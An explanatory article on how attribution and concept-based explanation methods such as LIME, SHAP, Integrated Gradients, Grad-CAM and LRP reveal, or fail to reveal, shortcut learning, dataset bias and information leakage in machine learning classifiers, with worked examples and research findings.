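# Using explanations to detect shortcut learning, dataset bias and information leakage in machine learning

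## Why a good test score can hide a wrong reason

A machine learning model is a program built from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers collect inputs such as chest X-rays, label each one with the answer they want (such as "pneumonia" or "healthy"), and use a training procedure to adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. They set some of the examples aside before training, then measure how often the trained model is right on this held-out data. That score is the usual evidence that the model works.

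A test score measures how often a model is right, but doesn't show what its answers are based on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the model could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone. Developers can catch this kind of reliance before a model goes into use with explanation methods, which are techniques for finding out what a model's outputs depend on.

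### Clever Hans

Reaching a correct answer for the wrong reason is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans tapped out the answers to sums, calendar questions and musical puzzles with his hoof. He answered strangers even when von Osten was away, and a commission of thirteen men looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran experiments on Hans. The English edition of his account, *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), reports that Hans tapped the numeral on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present did. In tests with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the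 tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right number, which stopped it. When Pfungst asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and deliberately held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

Hans's answers had been right and nobody had cheated, but the test was flawed because, until that autumn, the people who questioned him had almost always known the answer. More questions of the same kind would have given him more chances to use the same cue.

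### Shortcuts, biased data, leakage and drift

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental association changes. A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the dataset but has no meaningful connection to the task. In the pneumonia case, the metal token is the spurious feature, and "guess pneumonia if the token belongs to a hospital with many cases" is the shortcut.

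*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious features, which are properties of the data, from shortcuts, which are properties of the model. A dataset can contain a spurious feature that the model doesn't use as a shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports on sound classifiers whose training recordings paired each target sound with a particular background: applause with laughter, birds with wind, cars with male speech, liquids with female speech, and dogs with clocks. For four of the pairs, the models recognised the target better when the background was present. For dogs and clocks, the experiment found no sign of a shortcut. A suspicious pattern in a dataset is therefore a reason to examine the model, but not proof that the model relies on the pattern.

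Whether a feature is spurious also depends on what the model is for. In a standard test case, models sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and they tend to rely on whether the background is water or land. This is a mistake if the aim is to recognise the bird, but it would be the right method if the aim were to sort the pictures by habitat. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether a feature is spurious, because this can't be calculated from the data alone.

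Many known cases of shortcut learning come from medicine. *RoentMod*, a study of chest X-ray models, lists shortcuts such as markers that reveal the hospital or ward, traces of a patient's age, sex and size, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. *SHORTKIT-ML* adds a dataset in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels perfectly, and models that used chest drains to identify collapsed lungs. Because drains are part of the treatment, a model that looks for them finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

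Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the part of the world it should represent. In 2011, Torralba and Efros showed how strong this bias can be with a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier guesses which dataset an image came from. Classifiers of the time did this quite accurately. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) repeats the game with three large modern datasets and transforms the images to find out which types of visual information reveal the source. Dataset bias produces a spurious feature only if it affects some labels more than others. If every photograph in a dataset shows daylight, a model trained on it may fail at night, but daylight cannot help the model tell a cow from a horse.

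Better sampling removes only some spurious features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes spurious features created by sampling, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, from those that exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time over water, so even a perfectly representative set of photographs would contain that association.

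Information leakage is the use, in training or evaluation, of information that would not be available when the model makes real predictions. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as introducing information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from features that included drugs used to treat it. Leakage is common. Princeton University's running list of the same name, which accompanies their paper, counted 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

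How much leakage and shortcuts overlap depends on the definition of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan define it broadly, as any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from collecting, sampling or preprocessing the data, and they count the poor transfer of pneumonia models between hospitals as a subtle case. Under the narrower definition, a hospital token is not leakage, because it would be on the next scan too. Leakage can also occur when there is nothing wrong with any feature. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a screening model for eye diseases whose developers first split the data by image, so pictures of one patient could end up in both training and test data. When they split by patient instead, macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false positives and averages over the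 diseases) fell from 0.931 to 0.623. Some of that fall may come from a changed mix of cases, but much of the earlier score came from recognising patients in the training data.

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and labels, but *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any change in the distribution of the data and calls a change in the input–label relation "real drift". Distribution shift is the general term for any difference between training data and later data. Suppose a pneumonia epidemic fills a hospital that used to see few cases. The hospital's token now goes with a different diagnosis, so a model that relies on the token fails, while a model that examined the lungs would lose little accuracy. If doctors change what counts as pneumonia, both models lose accuracy.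 Drift can therefore expose a shortcut, but a drop in accuracy after deployment does not prove that the model used one.

### Why a random split cannot reveal a shortcut

Developers usually choose the held-out examples at random. This guards well against overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. It does not protect against shortcuts, because a random split leaves every regularity in the collection about equally common in the training and held-out examples.

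In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules solve the original task, since the pictures can be classified by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three rules pass a test that uses the original layout, so the score doesn't show which one the network learned.

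The same is true of a partial association, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose half the X-rays in a large set come from patients with some disease and half from healthy people. One clinic's machine leaves a small mark in the corner, which appears on 80% of the diseased images and 20% of the healthy ones. The developers draw 200 test images at random, and the sample happens to match these proportions exactly. A rule that uses only the mark predicts "disease" if it is present and "healthy" if it is not.

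| Test images | Random split | Mark balanced | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, mark | 80 | 50 | right |
| Disease, no mark | 20 | 50 | wrong |
| Healthy, mark | 20 | 50 | wrong |
| Healthy, no mark | 80 | 50 | right |
| Accuracy | 160 of 200 = 80% | 100 of 200 = 50% | |

The rule scores 80% without using any medical information, and its accuracy drops to 50% once the mark is equally common in both classes. The random test set contains evidence against the rule, because the rule gets 40 of its images wrong. The rule's worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, is zero in both columns. But someone can compute that figure only if they think to sort the images by the mark. If the mark had appeared on every diseased image and no healthy one, the random test set would have contained no images that the rule gets wrong.

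Real models tend to rely on both valid evidence and shortcuts. Suppose that half the images, marked or not, are clear enough for a model to judge correctly from the lungs, and that it uses the mark for the rest. It scores 90% on the random split and 75% on the balanced set. A competing model that ignores the mark and gets 85% on both would score lower on the random split, so developers choosing by that score would ship the worse model. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that, in practice, the data developers use to select and evaluate models often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so high scores persist until deployment.

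The mixed model also shows why training favours the mark, which indicates the label in cases where the lungs do not. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) bases its formal definition on this situation, dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but only during training and not in deployment. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. This definition is precise but a little too narrow, because it excludes the stars and moons example, where the network used location even though shape alone determined the label.

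The model in that example probably relied on the mark because it was easy to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that labels specify the correct answer but not how to reach it, and that training tends to favor whichever predictive feature is simpler to learn or less noisy. More data of the same kind does not help much. Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, and in the example above, a million X-rays with the same proportions would leave the mark just as useful.

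*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a classifier trained on a pneumonia benchmark using only properties of the image files, such as their dimensions, size and compression settings, and not the images themselves. In cross-validation on the training pool, with one fifth of the data held out at a time, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.992. On the benchmark's official test set, whose files did not follow the same pattern, it scored 0.496. Anyone who had pooled the images and split them again at random could have reported nearly perfect pneumonia detection from a classifier that used no image content.

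This result does not show that ordinary image models for the benchmark use such traces. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, rightly concludes that when probes of this type succeed, "the benchmark, not the model, deserves scrutiny". The 80% in the table is a sound estimate of the model's performance as long as the clinic's machine keeps leaving its marks in the same proportions, but it does not measure how well the model recognises the disease.

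### What the different explanations return

Someone has to suspect the mark before anyone can balance it, and explanations can raise that suspicion. Most are post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them after training. Attribution methods take a trained model and one input, and score how much each feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) contributed to that prediction. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap. Concept-based methods take the model and a set of examples of some human-recognisable property, such as stripes or a watermark, and measure how strongly the model's outputs respond to that property. They often use a concept direction, which is a direction in the network's internal activations that represents the property. Other methods take one prediction and the training set, and rank the training examples that did most to push the model towards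 or away from that prediction. If the top ten have nothing in common but a logo, the model may be relying on the logo. Surrogate methods use many inputs and the complex model's outputs on them to build a small decision tree or list of rules that imitates the model. A person can read the rules, and the fidelity, which is the share of cases in which the two models agree, indicates how far to trust the imitation. A language model, which produces text, can also write out its reasoning as a series of steps along with its answer. That text is the model's own output rather than a measurement of the model, and it may omit what decided the answer.

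Delzer and Bender also describe counterfactual explanations, which change an input just enough to flip the model's decision. If erasing a mark changes the prediction from "disease" to "healthy", it is easy to see that the prediction depended on the mark. None of these methods identifies a feature as spurious. A heatmap can show that the corner of an X-ray matters to a prediction, but a radiologist has to recognise that nothing in that corner bears on the disease.

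### From a suspicion to a repair

Developers start an investigation by running an explanation method on a range of predictions. They should include correct predictions, because a shortcut produces correct answers as long as its association with the label holds. In the X-ray example, the heatmaps of many diseased images highlight one corner. Developers then form a testable hypothesis from that observation, in this case that the model uses the clinic's mark as evidence of disease.

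To confirm that the model uses the mark, the developers have to intervene. They paste the mark onto healthy images or erase it from diseased ones, keep everything else the same, and check whether the predictions change. Pfungst did the equivalent when he made Hans tap 14. His work also shows that an intervention can seem to remove the cue without doing so. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it look as if the horse did not need to see anyone.

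Once the developers have confirmed the suspicion, they trace the feature to its source, because otherwise the next batch of data will have the same flaw. The source may be a particular machine, a rule for choosing patients or a script that crops and saves the files. Then they collect marked images of healthy people, remove the mark from every image, or build a test set in which the mark is equally common in both classes.

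After removing a shortcut, practitioners retrain the model and inspect it again, because it may still rely on another one. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not fix the problem, since the model could still infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

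## How attributions expose a shortcut in a single prediction

An attribution method needs a baseline to measure how much a mark in the corner of an X-ray contributed to a prediction. The baseline could be the same image without the mark, the average patient's X-ray, or a black image. Common methods use different baselines, and the choice can determine whether a shortcut appears in the explanation.

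### LIME and the husky in the snow

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, compares an input with damaged copies of itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. For a photograph, it has four steps:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and run the model on each copy.
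3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the original model's output from the patches that are present, using only a few patches (ten, for example).

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. A patch gets a large positive coefficient if the classifier's confidence tends to drop when that patch is grey. For text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier, but it has to run the classifier thousands of times. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

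Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained without many of these words, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Most crowd workers who saw explanations from both versions correctly picked the second as better.

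The best-known LIME example is a small user study in the same paper. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered some questions, saw the same photographs again with LIME's explanations, and answered again.

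| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the cue was easy to spot. It was a large, visible part of the picture, both errors pointed to it, and 12 students had thought of it unaided. No comparison group saw the photographs and questions again without explanations, so part of the change may come simply from seeing them twice.

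### Shapley values

Removing one feature at a time can make important features seem unimportant. If either of two clues is enough for a diagnosis, removing just one doesn't change it. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem by considering every combination of features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them into a method called SHAP.

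Let n be the number of features, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is a sum over all sets S that do not contain i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in the expected output when feature i becomes known in addition to S. The first bracket weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when the features become known one by one in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average of this change over all possible orders.

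The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, a property known as efficiency, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property, give a missing feature a score of zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's coefficients do not generally satisfy all of these conditions, but Lundberg and Lee found a way to weight the damaged copies so that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values. Such methods matter in practice because 30 features have more than a billion subsets.

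A linear model with independent features requires no approximation. Learning the value of feature i changes the expected output by the same amount no matter which other feature values are known, so the formula reduces to aᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ), where aᵢ is the feature's weight.

Take an invented model that scores patients for a lung disease. It uses a grade for cloudiness in the lungs, degrees of fever, and a 1 or 0 for whether the X-ray carries one clinic's mark:

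score = 0.5 × cloudiness + 0.4 × fever + 4 × mark

The model flags any patient who scores above 4. One patient has slightly cloudy lungs, a mild fever and a marked X-ray.

| Feature | Weight | This patient | Average patient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5 |
| Fever | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 |
| Mark | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 × (1 − 0.2) = 3.2 |
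| Score | | 5.9 | 2.0 | total 3.9 |

The mark accounts for 3.2 of the 3.9 points that separate this patient from the average, or 82%. A doctor reading this explanation can see at once that something is wrong. Without the mark, the same patient would score 1.9 and the model would not flag the case. The mark's Shapley value would then be 4 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.8, still the largest of the three in absolute value, because the absence of a mark also shifts the model's score.

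The mark's Shapley value depends on which patients supply the averages. Suppose the developers use only patients from the clinic that leaves the mark. Everyone in that group has it, so the mean is 1 and the mark's Shapley value is 4 × (1 − 1) = 0. The model still adds four points for the mark, but the explanation no longer shows this.

### Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP

Faster methods for neural networks use the network's internal calculations. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Because it reflects only tiny changes, the gradient can miss a feature that the output depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only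 reason the output is 1. Similarly, if a watermark has already pushed a network's output close to its maximum, the watermark's gradient could be near zero.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that should contain no information, usually a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

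Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Usually, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so users can check the calculation. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that identified what kind of answer a question called for, they found that the network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

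The baseline can also hide a shortcut. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so a solid black label on an X-ray gets a score of zero no matter how much the network relies on it.

An explanation can pass the completeness check without being the only correct one. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths from baseline to input also satisfy completeness. The original Integrated Gradients paper argued that the straight line was special, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple function. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is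 (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line. Shapley values give each number half, because the output stays at zero until both have been raised. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale and has no baseline. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last layer produces a feature map, a small grid that records where in the image its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a map and averages these gradients to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, so the final heatmap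 omits evidence against the class. The heatmap is often only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. This is fine enough to highlight a corner of an X-ray, but not to separate a small token from the tissue beside it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

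Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to that neuron. If a neuron has relevance 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. In this basic form, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. LRP has no explicit baseline, but Lundberg and Lee note that it is equivalent to a comparison with a reference state in which every neuron's activation is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that two networks that always give the same outputs can receive different LRP explanations, because the scores depend on how the network computes its output.

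### The horse classifier and the watermark

LRP revealed the classic example of a shortcut that nobody had planted. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reported it first, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) made it widely known. Both papers compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that applies a linear classifier to a statistical summary of the small local patterns in an image.

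The neural network had a higher overall mean average precision (a score that rewards ranking the right images first) than the Fisher vector model, at 72.1% against 60.0%. For horses, though, the two were almost equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%. In the heatmaps, the neural network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's lay mostly on a photographer's copyright tag in the bottom left corner. When the researchers went back to the dataset, they found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, which users of the benchmark had missed for years.

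The team then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse. The high relevance in the corner of its heatmap disappeared, while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The neural network's prediction and heatmap hardly changed. The researchers also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher vector model correctly classified as not containing a horse. When they pasted the tag onto this picture, the model detected a horse.

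These edits show that the tag could decide a prediction. The model's average heatmap over many horse pictures was also strongest at the bottom and in the bottom left corner, which is evidence that the model relied on the tag more generally. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that most attribution analyses of shortcuts instead go image by image, without statistical tests on the whole dataset.

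The tag can't explain the whole score, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and in those the model used hurdles and other surroundings. It also recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the models. The Fisher vector model computed separate summaries for different parts of each image, which made it easy to give weight to one corner. The neural network had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. But the network also used a shortcut, which the researchers found only after grouping its heatmaps by similarity.

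### What an attribution cannot say

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction, but not which property of those parts mattered. The heatmaps of a classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell doctors from nurses highlighted faces and hairstyles. This suggests that the classifier used gender, but people had to infer that from the maps. A highlighted copyright tag is easy to interpret because it looks like nothing else in the picture. High scores over the lungs in an X-ray are harder to interpret, because they could come from signs of disease, a chest drain or the image texture of a particular scanner. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes this problem as knowing "where" without knowing "what". It found that attribution maps helped people less when the features distinguishing the classes looked more alike, and that they did not help at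 all on its ImageNet task.

Attributions also can't isolate a property that is spread over the whole image, such as blur or brightness. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". LIME cannot explain this model by showing which patches are present. Or suppose a linear model uses only the average brightness of a 224 by 224 image. Each of the 50,176 pixels then has the same tiny weight, so by the formula for linear models, its score depends on how much brighter it is than usual. On an X-ray, the highest scores might fall on the ribs, and a viewer could easily conclude that the model relies on bones.

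Real heatmaps can be just as hard to interpret. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), networks learned to identify which collection a chest X-ray came from. Some of their Grad-CAM maps seemed to highlight anatomical structures at random, and the researchers inferred that pixel intensity and texture mattered. That is plausible, but a map that seems random is weak evidence for any particular cause. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps on detectors of AI-generated pictures, where the evidence is a texture statistic spread across the image. The paper limits this conclusion to its own task because several attribution methods have beaten a random baseline on images of objects. Researchers can test for this kind of failure directly by planting a known property in the images, as *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*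 (2021) does with blur, brightness and hue.

Correlated features cause a different problem, because they can share the credit for one shortcut. Suppose the patient table in the lung example also has a clinic code that always matches the mark, but the model uses only the mark. In Lundberg and Lee's original definition, v(S) takes correlations into account, so knowing the code is as good as knowing the mark. Whichever comes first in the order gets all 3.2 points, so each gets 1.6 on average, and the explanation credits a column that the model never uses. Many SHAP programs treat features as independent instead, which would give the code zero and the mark 3.2. But that doesn't help if training has divided the weight of 4 equally among ten matching columns. Each then scores 0.32, below cloudiness at 0.5, so the shortcut no longer ranks first, although the model depends on it as much as before.

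The way a table stores a feature can change the explanation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained a model on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. They then divided the age scale into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. The model and the explanation software stayed the same, but the SHAP value for age fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. When they also retrained the model on the grouped ages, the rank of age moved by up to 20 places for some people. The retraining result is weaker evidence against SHAP, because a model that receives less precise ages may really rely on them less.

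Someone could use this effect to hide a feature. Hwang and colleagues had an optimisation program choose age ranges that would push age down the ranking without changing the model. The explanations still agreed with the model's original decision for at least 88% of people. On a second task, predicting who had public health insurance, merging Black and White people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

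Ordinary data preparation can unintentionally hide a shortcut in the same way. Developers often use one-hot encoding, which turns a categorical feature into one yes/no column for each possible value. A hospital name with 50 possible values becomes 50 columns, and its influence may be spread over many of them. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of all columns from the same original feature. This restores the hospital's total, but it can't recover information lost when developers merge categories or group ages into ranges.

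## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts nobody suspected

Heatmaps exposed the horse watermark, but one success does not show how often they work. Nobody knows how many shortcuts people have missed with heatmaps, or how many highlighted corners were false alarms. To measure this, researchers need models whose shortcuts they know in advance, so they plant the shortcuts themselves.

Whether an explanation succeeds depends on its purpose. An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag wants to confirm it. An engineer with no suspicion hopes the explanations will reveal whatever is wrong. A hospital may want to conclude from normal-looking explanations that a model uses no shortcuts.

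### Planting a tag, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't suspect. Their starting example is an engineer who receives a finished model for grading knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

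The researchers used three tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They altered the training images of one class by adding a small hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. In one version of the hand data, for example, every pre-puberty image had the tag.

Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, so they measured reliance with a spurious score:

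spurious score = P(model predicts class c with the signal added | model predicts another class without it)

Here c is the class that had the signal in training. If a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to stages other than "pre-puberty", and pasting in the tag changes 180 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", its spurious score is 180/200 = 0.9. The researchers called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

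### What the heatmaps showed

The researchers compared the heatmaps from the two kinds of model using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. Two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. The researchers treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

For a known signal, they took a spurious model's heatmap of a tagged image and compared it with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For an unknown signal, they compared the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal model on untagged images. If those look alike, nothing in them would alert the engineer. For false alarms, they took a normal model's heatmap of a tagged image and compared it with the spurious model's heatmap and with the ideal map. These are the scores for the tag in hand X-rays:

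| Comparison | A good method scores | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | high | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal | low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, against spurious model | low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against ideal map | low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Guided Backprop computes a variant of the gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network.

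The methods highlighted a tag that the model relied on. They were much worse with blur, where the known-signal scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all tasks and methods. Even someone who suspected that the model relied on blur would have had trouble confirming it from these heatmaps.

The explanations also highlighted tags that the model did not rely on, most clearly with the dog classifiers. With plain gradients, the spurious model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal tag map, and the normal model's had a similarity of 0.76. A person looking at either model's heatmaps would have suspected the tag, but only the spurious model relied on it.

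Guided Backprop had the highest scores for known tags, but it also had the highest scores for false alarms on every task. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods of this type are insensitive to a network's later layers. To that extent, Guided Backprop works like an image filter and would pick out a tag regardless of the model.

The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. For the tag, every method except Guided Backprop scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or close to it on the researchers' own scale. So the two models' heatmaps of untagged images did differ. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. That is reasonable, since the engineer has no normal model to compare hers with, and two normal models trained from different random starting points would also produce somewhat different heatmaps.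 But the conclusion doesn't follow from the scores alone, because they don't measure whether a person would notice anything odd in the heatmaps.

The researchers also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method based on concept directions. When they supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the spurious models' reliance on it and raised no false alarms for normal models, but it failed on blur. When they supplied only what a radiologist would examine, such as finger joints, forearm bones and the wrist, a statistical test could not distinguish the spurious models' scores from those of the normal models. TCAV therefore detected a shortcut only when someone had thought to test for it.

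ACE, an automated variant, avoids this by cutting images into segments and using them as candidate concepts. But its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and ACE was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Rankings of influential training examples had a similar limit. For a tagged test image, a spurious model's top-ranked training images included more tagged ones, but the engineer would have to choose a tagged image and then notice what the results had in common. A common quality check for such rankings, which counts how many top-ranked images belong to the test image's true class, was misleading because spurious models scored better on it than normal ones.

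### Two hundred people judging a dog classifier

To find out what people would notice, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group explicitly about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw a model's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The medians were:

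| Participants saw | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that no explanation was effective for participants who had not been told about spurious signals, because none led them to reject the spurious model. Only participants who knew what to look for and saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

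"Ineffective" is slightly too strong a word for these results. Among participants who had not been told, heatmaps and TCAV scores lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. The paper marks the lower medians as statistically significant. These explanations therefore made people more cautious about the spurious model, but a median of 3 is only the middle of the scale and would probably not have stopped them from using it. Training examples lowered both models' ratings equally, so they did not help participants tell the models apart.

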